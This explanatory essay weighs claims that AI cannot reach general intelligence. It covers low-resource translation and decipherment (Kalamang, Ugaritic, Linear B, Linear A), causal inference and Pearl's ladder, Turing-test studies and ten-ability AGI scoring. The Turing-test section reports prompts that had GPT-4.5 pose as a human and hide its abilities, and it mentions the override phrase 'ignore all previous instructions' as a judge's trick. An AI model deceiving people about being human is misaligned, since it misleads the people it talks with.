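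Tanzer and colleagues concluded that language models can learn to translate Kalamang from the book. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book helped. The book has about 500 pages, with grammatical explanations and more than 1,000 translated examples. They gave the explanations and the examples separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The scores below measure how closely the letters and words of a translation match a reference translation, where 100 is a perfect match.

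| Material given to the model | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the text but account for most of the improvement. Adding the explanations raised the score by 3.6 points in one translation direction and slightly lowered it in the other. Aycock and colleagues think even this gain came from vocabulary, because the explanations contain some Kalamang words that the examples lack. Across all their prompts, the share of test words that appeared in the material predicted the score well.

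The model did make some use of grammar when its task was to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a scrambled one. A summary of the language's features, such as its word order, improved its accuracy by up to three percentage points over the examples alone. So Aycock and colleagues' result is about translation, and doesn't show that language models can't learn grammar from a description.

A small translation program was also trained on the book's examples for an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. Nobody would call this program generally intelligent, so a definition of AGI that required 34 points on this task would be almost trivial to meet.

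A higher bar would need a good measure of human performance, which the test doesn't provide. People can learn some of a language from a book like this, but Aycock and colleagues point out that the human participant may also have learned from the test sentences while translating them. In a later evaluation by Google, this participant, who was not fluent in Kalamang, rated both the model's translations and their own. The book was also written to describe the language for linguists rather than to teach it.

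Machines therefore pass in part, judging by a 2024 model. Current models are much stronger, but they may have trained on the Kalamang book, which would make their scores harder to interpret. A claim that no language model could pass would need a score that people reach with the same book in a fixed time, and a reason why models must stay below it. Aycock and colleagues found that explanations added little for one model, but this does not show that all models must score below people.

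### A lost language with a known relative

Archaeologists who dig up clay tablets in an unknown language have no grammar book for it, but they may have a related language to compare it with. For example, scholars used Hebrew to decipher Ugaritic, a related Semitic language from the Bronze Age city of Ugarit.

Snyder, Barzilay and Knight (2010) wrote a program to repeat this decipherment, partly in answer to Robinson. They gave it texts in Ugaritic and Hebrew that were not translations of each other. The program matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to their Hebrew counterparts. It also looked for cognates, which are words with a common ancestor, like English "night" and German "Nacht". It found the right Hebrew word for 60% of the Ugaritic words that have a Hebrew cognate.

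Luo and colleagues raised this to 65.9% in 2019 with a neural network. The network learns to spell each word in the known language from its supposed partner in the lost one. The program then pairs up the two vocabularies again so that the network's spellings differ as little as possible from the real words, and repeats both steps with the new pairs. This works only because Luo and colleagues built in some facts about how languages change, including that sounds rarely swap places within a word. For example, "night" may become "Nacht" but is unlikely to become "thgin". When they removed this assumption, accuracy on Ugaritic fell to zero.

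Luo and colleagues also tested the program on Linear B, a later script from Crete and mainland Greece that writes an early form of Greek. Most of its signs stand for syllables, so one sign usually corresponds to two Greek letters. When every Linear B word had a Greek partner, the program found 84.7% of the partners. In a harder test, the Greek list contained only 455 names of people, gods and places, and about half of the Linear B words had no partner on it. The program matched 67.3% of the words that did. They chose names because comparisons with Greek place names had helped in the historical decipherment.

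The program had information that the original decipherers lacked. Luo and colleagues took the Greek names from a modern list of Linear B words, so scholars had already found every one of them in the script. The program also didn't have to identify the language as Greek. Michael Ventris, an architect and amateur linguist, had done that in 1952, building on years of statistical and grammatical analysis by Alice Kober.

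Robinson's claim is therefore false if decipherment means matching a script to a related language that someone has already identified. The claim is still open if finding the related language is part of the task. A program could try many languages and compare how well they fit, so it isn't obvious that this step requires an intuition that computers can't have. Anyone who thinks it does would have to show why such a search must fail.

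Very few people pass this version of the test, and they do so very slowly. Luo and colleagues write that a typical decipherment takes decades and a good deal of luck. A definition of AGI that compares machines with a well-educated adult wouldn't require them to pass this test, but one that compares them with the best human experts might.

Current language models can't take the same test fairly, because their training text includes a lot about Linear B and how Ventris deciphered it. A fairer test would use an invented language. A linguist could derive it from a real one through plausible sound changes, write it in a new script, and give the same texts to models and to people who had never seen them.

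### Translation without a relative or a bilingual text

Many people think decipherment is impossible without some known language or bilingual text to start from. Mint's *Cracking the code*, a reprint from The Conversation, calls this a hard ceiling for AI. It argues that a model with enough Minoan text might learn to produce fluent Minoan but not what any of the words refer to, which is the grounding problem again.

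This is probably too strong as a general rule. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) studied when translation is possible without any translated examples. They hope to translate the calls of sperm whales one day, but they illustrate the idea with Welsh. Suppose a reader knows these English sentences:

- sharks eat salmon
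- salmon eat herring
- sharks eat sharks
- herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans)

The reader then sees three sentences in Welsh:

- bwytaodd siarc siarc
- bwytaodd eog bennog
- bwytaodd siarc eog

"Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind in the English sentences, so "siarc" is probably "shark". "Eog" is the other word that occurs with "siarc", which suggests it means "salmon", leaving "bennog" as "herring". These guesses are roughly right. They rely on both languages describing the same facts about which animals eat which.

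Goldwasser and colleagues turned this into a theorem about random networks of facts. Their method chooses the translation that sounds most plausible given what the reader already knows. With high probability, its error rate is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

Here n and r are the numbers of things that the known and unknown languages have words for, d is the average number of facts about each thing, and m is the number of sentences in the unknown language. The agreement between the two sets of facts, α, is 1 if they agree completely and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

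More text reduces only the square-root term of the limit, which halves when m is four times as large. The rest of the limit is fixed. For example, if two kinds of fish eat the same animals and have the same predators, no number of sentences about feeding will show which is which. Richer languages are easier to decipher because doubling the number of facts about each thing halves the fixed part. Halving the agreement makes the fixed part four times as large.

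The theorem shows that translation doesn't always require a bilingual text or a related language, since knowledge of a common world can replace them. Goldwasser and colleagues also mention that programs have learned to translate between English and French with little or no translated text, though the two languages are related and have a vast amount of text. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can translate a particular language. Goldwasser and colleagues write that their models are not meant to describe natural language accurately, and they ignore how long it would take to find the best translation. They also prove, for a second model, that some translation problems have a minimum error that no method can avoid, including a human translator's.

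Translation between text embeddings gives some idea of how much text such methods need. Many programs turn a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two programs usually produce lists that have nothing obvious in common. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate one program's lists into another's, using a million texts for each program, with no text in both sets.

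The network had to produce lists that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones, recover the original list when it translated back, and keep similar texts close together. Jha and colleagues then gave it new texts and compared each translation with 8,192 candidates. Across 20 pairings of five programs, the closest candidate was correct 82% to 100% of the time. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, the figure was as low as 1% for some pairings.

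For one pairing, they also tried less text on the side being translated. With 50,000 texts of 64 tokens each, the network was still right 81% of the time, but with 10,000 texts, or about 640,000 tokens, it was right only 1% of the time. It failed even though it had a million texts from the other side and both sides came from the same collection of English material. This is a limit of one method, and a better one might need less text. The results suggest that machines can sometimes translate without an anchor when they have plenty of text, but archaeologists rarely have that much.

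### Linear A

The Minoans used Linear A from about 1800 to 1450 BC. According to Aletihad's *هل يستطيع الذكاء الاصطناعي فك رموز اللغات القديمة؟*, a summary of the article that Mint reprinted, the surviving texts contain no more than 7,500 signs. Jha and colleagues' method failed with about 100 times as much text, although that text was counted in tokens, which are not quite the same unit as signs. Many of the Linear A inscriptions are inventories of traded goods, which provide little evidence about the language.

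Scholars think they can pronounce much of Linear A. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) explains that it shares 60 core signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess the sounds of those signs from Linear B. Another 13 signs have no accepted sound. Ancient Origins Unleashed's *The Lost Language AI Still Cannot Read* notes that the resulting words don't match any known language. Scholars have therefore partly deciphered Linear A if decipherment means recovering sounds, but not if it means recovering meanings.

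We can't use Shannon's formula to work out whether 7,500 signs are enough to decipher Linear A. Codebreakers reject wrong keys because they know what the language looks like, and D in the formula measures how much this knowledge helps. Nobody knows what Minoan looks like, so we can't dismiss a reading as gibberish. Counting how often the signs repeat doesn't solve this, because swapping the sounds "ka" and "ti" throughout the texts would leave every pattern of repetition the same. The size of the key is also unknown, because a key to Linear A would have to include the vocabulary and grammar as well as the sounds.

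In June 2026, Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, claimed to have deciphered Linear A. He started by guessing that a word in a prayer formula came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell", then used programs written by AI to check the idea against the rest of the inscriptions. Mint reports that he assigned values to 40 signs, compiled a dictionary of 408 words and concluded that the language was an extinct relative of Hebrew and Aramaic. Cyrus Gordon had argued in 1957 that Linear A recorded a Semitic language, but he didn't convince most of the field.

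None of these reports describes an independent confirmation. AI Clambake, whose author knows Di Mino socially, said experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. Mint also described it as under review, and Ancient Origins Unleashed still describes Linear A as undeciphered. Even if the claim is right, it would be weak evidence that a language model can decipher a script by itself, because Mint says Di Mino came up with the central idea and the AI did the checking.

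The reviewers have good reason to be cautious. Aletihad notes that the collection is so small that any hypothesis can find some chance matches. If someone compiles a dictionary of 408 words and can choose each meaning from 1,000 possibilities, the choices take about 10 bits per word, or roughly 4,000 bits in total, compared with 88 for the key to a substitution cipher. A real decipherer has less freedom, since the meanings should fit the sounds of related languages. But an extinct relative can have its own sounds and words, so a poor match is easy to explain away.

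A translation that makes sense doesn't prove that a decipherment is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. A better test is to fix the proposed sound values and dictionary, then apply them to inscriptions that weren't used to produce them. Some Linear A signs stand for whole words, such as types of goods. If the dictionary gave sensible meanings for the words next to these signs on a newly found tablet, chance would be a less likely explanation.

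A very hard test of AGI might require a system to read Linear A. No person has done this, and the surviving texts may be compatible with many readings, in which case no person or machine could know which one is right. Nobody has proved that the texts are this ambiguous, and a single bilingual tablet could help both people and machines find the right reading. Linear A would count against machines in particular only if people read it from the existing texts and someone then showed that no machine could do the same.

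## Tests of causal inference

Different causes can produce exactly the same observations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl concluded from this that systems that only find patterns in observed data can't reason about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites him as also arguing that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. If both claims are right, no system that only finds patterns in observed data can be AGI.

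### The causal ladder

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. First-level questions are about associations between observations, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Second-level questions are about the effects of an action, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Third-level questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

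Suppose two lamps in a window across the street are always both on or both off, and each is on half the time. Lamp X may have a sensor that switches on lamp Y, or a hidden timer may control both. Someone who only watches the window can't tell which, because Y is on whenever X is on in both cases. But if they switch on X by hand, Y comes on with certainty if X controls it. If the timer controls both lamps, Y ignores the change and is still on half the time. In Pearl's notation, "do" means that someone sets X, whatever would normally have determined it:

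| | X controls Y | A hidden timer controls both |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y on, given X on) | 1 | 1 |
| P(Y on, given do(X on)) | 1 | 1/2 |

A few experiments help, but watching for another thousand nights doesn't. If Y stays off when someone switches on X, then X doesn't control Y. If Y is on in all ten of ten experiments run at random times, the timer is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce this result in only one of every 1,024 sets of ten, on average.

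Experiments can leave third-level questions open. Suppose half the patients survive in both arms of a drug trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have survived without it. The trial gives the same figures either way, so it can't establish whether the drug killed a patient who took it and died.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this kind of ambiguity is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that data from one level almost never settle all the questions on the next. "Almost never" means that a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions exist only for the step from the second level to the third. For example, if experiments show that Y always does whatever X does, they also show what Y would have done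 if X had been off.

More data and faster computers can't overcome this limit, but extra assumptions can. If we know that the lamps have no hidden common cause and that Y can't affect X, watching them is enough to conclude that X controls Y. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. Much of their field is about which assumptions are enough to answer which questions.

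They also give a medical example where the wrong assumption would be deadly. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But the drug kills everyone without resistance. If every patient took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Someone who had only the first two figures, and didn't know how doctors chose their patients, might recommend the drug to everyone.

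The theorem concerns what the data contain, so it limits a person with only the survival figures as much as a machine. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) calculates how much information about interventions can be missing from observational data. In the family of cases it studies, a description of fixed length answers every question about observations, however many variables there are, but answering every question about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables. These are worst cases, and the paper concludes only that training on observations alone need not produce competence at interventions.

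### Text about causes

Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes Pearl as saying that deep learning's impressive achievements "amount to just curve fitting". He argued that a system that optimises any property of its observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays on the first level.

This is true of a system that observes only whether the lamps are on. A language model might also read a note from the electrician saying that both lamps are on the same timer. The note is also observed text, but it contains the answer to a second-level question. The theorem still holds, because the data now include the causal information that was missing.

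In *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?*, Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) called this a "loop hole" in the theorem. The same group formalized it a year later in *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), which points out that someone can learn that temperature falls with altitude either by inferring it from measurements taken in many places or by reading it on Wikipedia.

Their formal example starts from a real correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, and assumes that wealth explains both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich countries eat a lot of chocolate and, independently, half of the rich countries have many laureates. Poor countries do neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do, because they are all rich. Making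 every country eat more chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter. Inferring this takes more than the figures for chocolate and laureates, such as a text stating that wealth causes both. Zečević and colleagues call a source of such texts a "meta" model, meaning that one can answer questions about interventions in something else by observing it.

Pearl accepted much of this. When Mackenzie (2023) interviewed him about ChatGPT and GPT-4, he said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not considered that the training text might contain causal information. According to a summary of a later conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he again said that language models can learn from the causal models in what people write. His claim that pattern-finding systems can't reason about causes therefore fails for systems trained on human text, at least if answering causal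 questions that someone has already answered counts as reasoning about causes.

### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues maintain that language models "cannot be causal". They conjecture that a model is a "causal parrot", which answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to predict the text.

Proving the conjecture would require finding the source of the causal facts in the training data, showing that reciting these facts minimised the training error, and showing that models do give them as answers. The researchers consider the first two steps infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they tested only what models answer. They tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Luminous from the German company Aleph Alpha, and OPT from Meta.

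One set of questions was about everyday physics, such as what it means for a table if a ball rolls off it. Another asked about causal chains of up to ten letters, such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" A third used short chains of words instead of letters.

| Questions | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics (36) | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |
| Chains of letters (20) | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
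| Chains of words (15) | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |

Worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on the letter chains to 100%. Luminous's score rose to 75% and OPT's to 80%, but always answering "yes" would score 75%, and with some prompts both models gave the same answer to every question.

GPT-4 needed no worked examples for the letter chains. Zečević and colleagues suspect that it had seen their questions, since they had already published an earlier version of the paper, but they say they can't prove it. This is a reasonable explanation for the physics questions and letter chains, but a weaker one for the word chains, which they don't mark as possibly leaked. Six of the word-chain questions were about the invented things "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", whose effects GPT-4 could not have learned from any text, and it answered all six correctly.

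A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 merely applied a general rule from its training text, namely that causes form chains. But applying a general rule to things one has never heard of is a good part of what people call reasoning, and if the conjecture allows this, it no longer separates models from students who learned the rule at school. The test also had only six yes/no questions, and random guessing would get them all right once in 64 attempts on average.

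Zečević and colleagues tested recall and got a different result. They took six small published examples with an accepted diagram of causes and asked the models about every pair of variables. One example, about cancer, has five variables and so 20 possible arrows. The diagrams from GPT-3 and GPT-4 differed from the accepted one by about seven arrows on average. For GPT-3, a change of wording could alter the diagram substantially. GPT-4 was therefore unreliable on facts it could have recited but correct on the invented words, which isn't what one would expect from a model that only repeats its training text. Some of the questions were strange, though. When asked whether an earthquake makes John call, GPT-4 reasonably answered that it didn't know who John was.

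Researchers had reported that language models did well on a collection of 108 pairs of variables, where the task is to decide which variable in each pair causes the other. Zečević and colleagues object that the models received only the variables' names, such as altitude and temperature, and not the measurements. A high score on such well-known facts would show that a model can give the right answers, but not that it could have inferred them from data.

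### Tests that make recall less useful

Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two tests in 2023 that require more than recall. In Corr2Cause, the model is told which of several lettered variables are correlated and must decide whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects that cancel out exactly, A and B must both cause C. If C caused A and B, or if either affected the other through C, then A and B would be correlated. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet the lawn, but neither affects the other.

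The 17 language models in the study did little better than guessing. Further training on similar questions helped, but the trained models did much worse on questions with renamed variables or different wording. They had apparently learned something about the form of the questions rather than a general method.

CLadder contains about 10,000 yes/no questions from all three levels of the ladder. Each question supplies the causal relationships and the relevant probabilities, so a program can calculate the correct answer. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. It reached 70% with a prompt that led it through the steps of the calculation.

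These tests supply all the information needed to answer, so a low score is a failure to reason from that information. Neither result is an example of the limit in the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns missing information and does not prevent a later model from doing better on these tests. The 2023 scores are also too old to be strong evidence about current systems, although in May 2026 *The Causal Description Gap* still described language models' performance on causal benchmarks as uneven.

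### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A system that can act can switch on one of the lamps instead of relying on what someone has written about them. It has to know that this is worth trying, but it may be able to learn that from text. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan et al., 2023) asked whether someone who had only read a textbook about past experiments could run new ones successfully.

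The first experiment trained a small neural network to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. The network learned only from records of what the expert had seen and done.

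In these records, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in new episodes where D had the strongest influence on E. It experimented, found the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. They also checked whether a cruder method could explain this, such as relying on correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far. The network's choices matched the expert's considerably better than any of these methods did.

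A harder version had ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, and a cue marked those five. The network learned to test each of the five once and ignore the rest, even for combinations that had never occurred in training. As one would expect from the theorem, it still had to run the experiments, because observing the new system without intervening was not enough.

The study used Chinchilla, a language model that Google DeepMind had trained only to predict text. Chinchilla played a game with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. An object earned a reward if it was the odd one out in one particular property, but the model wasn't told which. It could change an object's features to find out, and then had to choose the right object in a final round. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could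 still succeed when the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Explanations can also resolve ambiguity in observations. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards alone could not show which property mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, while others learned to predict explanations about texture. In later tests, where a different object was unique in each property, the networks chose the object that was unique in the property their explanations had mentioned.

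Lampinen and colleagues use these results to answer both Pearl and the parrot argument. They argue that passive data are not always purely observational. A scientific paper reports interventions and their results, which are still evidence from interventions for someone who only reads about them. The internet is full of such reports, including ordinary accounts of how somebody fixed a computer program.

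The experiments refute the claim that passive training can never produce a general strategy for finding causes. It is less clear how far the strategy extends, because the systems had few variables, a short list of possible actions, and no causal loops like those in an economy. The networks also had an expert to imitate, and the researchers chose Chinchilla's worked examples based on how well they worked on similar tasks. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust results, and many deployed language models have had some active training.

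### Robust agents and causal models

Pearl's other claim, that human-level AI needs causal reasoning, has a partial proof. Richens and Everitt showed that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, regardless of how the agent is designed or trained.

Their proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices. The lamps give a simple version of the idea. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether lamp Y will be on. It knows that someone will force Y off with probability q, and will otherwise switch on X by hand. Let p be the probability that Y is on after someone switches on X. The agent should bet on "on" as long as

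$$(1-q)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If X controls Y, p is 1, and a good agent changes its bet when q reaches 1/2. If a hidden timer controls both lamps, p is 1/2, and the agent should bet on "off" as soon as q is above zero. An agent that changes its bet at q = 0.375 is acting as if p were 0.8. Someone who varies q and watches the bets can work out what the agent's behaviour implies about the effect of X on Y, without looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt do this for whole networks of causes, including causes the agent never observes directly.

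The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one. When regret is small, the maximum error in the reconstructed model grows roughly in proportion to it. With larger regret, weak causal links can disappear from the reconstruction. Another proof shows the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

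The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment that affects its score, and with every random mixture of these changes. The agent is told what has changed, which makes its task easier and so strengthens the result. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and it does not hold for a few finely balanced environments. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. This last assumption fits a doctor estimating a patient's risk better than a robot moving furniture, although Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended.

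The theorem supports the premise that AGI needs causal knowledge if AGI is defined as requiring robust behaviour in changed conditions. It gives much less support if the definition is a fixed list of exam questions. People wouldn't meet a definition that required good decisions after every change. Richens and Everitt expect that handling a smaller range of changes would still require some causal knowledge, but a less complete causal model.

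The theorem implies that a language model that adapted well enough would have learned a causal model. It doesn't show that language models lack one. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model, and so become robust, if its training data don't determine which model is correct. This rules out robust behaviour for a system that only watches the lamps and makes no further assumptions. Whether it also does so for a system trained on a large part of human writing depends on how much causal information that writing contains, which nobody has measured.

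### What "true" causal inference could mean

The claim that language models will never be capable of "true" causal inference could be about their answers, experiments or inner workings, and each version requires different evidence.

Correct answers are the easiest thing to test for. An examiner can invent a situation, calculate the answer and put the question to a model that can't have seen it. The question must contain enough information to be answered. If it doesn't establish which of two lamps controls the other, for example, a model that refuses to say has understood the problem. The test also needs a human score for the same questions. GPT-3 answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but many people make the same mistake. It answered correctly when the prompt hinted that most people get the question wrong.

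Choosing informative experiments is a stricter requirement, because the system has to notice what it doesn't know. A tester can count how many experiments a system needs to reliably achieve a goal, and compare this with how many people need and how many the best possible strategy needs. ARC-AGI-3, where systems learn the rules of unfamiliar games by acting, tests a related ability. Any test of this requirement has to let the system act, since a model given only a fixed set of observations would fail because it can't run experiments, as a person would.

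Testing for an inner causal model is harder, but possible. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which a network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in training. This is good evidence that the network used a model of the board and not just a list of common moves. Richens and Everitt use a weaker criterion, under which an agent has learned a causal model if someone could reconstruct the model from its choices, even if no separate part of the agent represents it. A definition of AGI would have to specify which of these two criteria an agent must meet, and a definition based only on performance would require neither.

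"True" can also mean something beyond these. Zečević and colleagues suggest that by understanding we mean learning from physical measurements, which reading the article does not involve. Willig and colleagues had earlier asked how far understanding causality differs from knowing about it, and left the question open. If no answer, experiment or measurement inside the system could show understanding, a sceptic can reject every result. The sceptic can call a correct answer to an old question recitation, a correct answer to a new question a recited rule, and a good experiment an imitation of a scientist.

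The parrot conjecture can be used in the same way, because its first two conditions are hard to check. To make it testable, its defenders could specify in advance a kind of question that a parrot would get wrong, such as one about invented causes with new rules for how they combine. If a model then did as well as people, the defenders would have to give up the conjecture for that kind of question. They couldn't just reply that the model had learned from text, because hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has run the study, so the same objection would exclude people.

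## Scoring the same systems under different definitions

Researchers have tested language models against several proposed standards for human-level intelligence. The same model can clearly meet one standard and clearly fail another. Much of the difference comes from choices that anyone defining AGI has to make, such as which tasks count, how well the model must perform and what software it may use.

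### The Turing test

In 1950 Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which one is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell.

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Interrogators saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and had five minutes to choose which was the human. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 of these games.

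Most games used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or Meta's Llama 3.1. In some of them, the model's instructions contained little more than the goal of convincing the interrogator that it was human, plus background such as recent news. In others, the model also had to play a shy 19-year-old gamer who uses slang, usually answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included the older OpenAI model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

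The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the real person in 73% of games when it played a character, and about half as often when it did not.

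The verdict also depends on the judges and the number of games. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its score isn't significantly below 50%, which is what guessing would produce. Without the character, GPT-4.5 failed with the students but passed with the Prolific group, where it won 32 of 76 games. With so few games, that score doesn't rule out a true win rate of 50%. The same share of wins over twice as many games would have ruled it out, so the test is easier to pass in a small study. Jones and Bergen conclude that the models do not robustly pass without the character.

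A year earlier, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) had used a simpler version of the test, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and judges whether it is human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore passes if the bar is 50%, but fails if it has to be judged human as often as people are.

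Few researchers took these results to settle whether machines are generally intelligent. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Their interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable signs that a witness was human was not knowing something that any AI should know. The test can therefore penalize a system for knowing more, which most definitions of AGI don't do. A machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass, and the winning instructions told GPT-4.5 to do so.

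Gullible judges, an old worry about the Turing test, don't explain why GPT-4.5 was picked as the human 73% of the time. A judge who believed both witnesses would still have to choose one, and would pick the machine about half the time. Even ELIZA's wins often had little to do with gullibility. Some interrogators chose it because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

A better objection is that the games were short, with a median of eight messages, and the judges were amateurs. They did best when they wrote something strange or used a standard trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. Experts with an hour and a cash prize might do much better.

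The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of successful behaviour is enough to show that a machine thinks. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the test results make this debate less hypothetical than it was for Turing and Searle. The results didn't end the debate, because Searle never claimed that machines would fail the test.

### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* covers many more abilities than a five-minute chat. It compares systems with a well-educated adult and relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and has shaped almost all the major clinical intelligence tests of recent decades. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI.

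| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
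| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The same marks support very different verdicts if someone combines them in another way:

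| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten abilities | 27% | 57% |
| Average of knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 45% | 90% |
| Average of the other six | 15% | 35% |
| Number of abilities with full marks | 0 | 2 |
| Score on the weakest ability | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 scored 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. These are roughly the abilities that schools test, so a definition based on written exams would put it close to AGI. But GPT-5 fails a rule that requires some success at every ability, because it scored nothing for storing new memories. That rule also gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same result, even though GPT-5 scored 30 points higher overall.

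Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Their definition is also stricter than an average, since a system reaches 100% only with full marks on everything.

Some individual weights are hard to defend. Speed consists of ten tests worth one point each, including one for using a mouse quickly, while all of algebra is worth two points.

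A single total makes more sense for people than for machines, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have held a parallel debate about general intelligence, largely without using the research on human testing. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but can't remember the previous day, a combination hardly any person has. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) calls such mixtures of superhuman and subhuman abilities "strange intelligence" and argues against placing AI on a single scale of intelligence.

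Across models, however, abilities tend to improve together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found many capabilities are highly correlated with the amount of computing used in training. A total score may therefore be a decent way to rank models but a poor guide to whether a particular model can do a particular thing.

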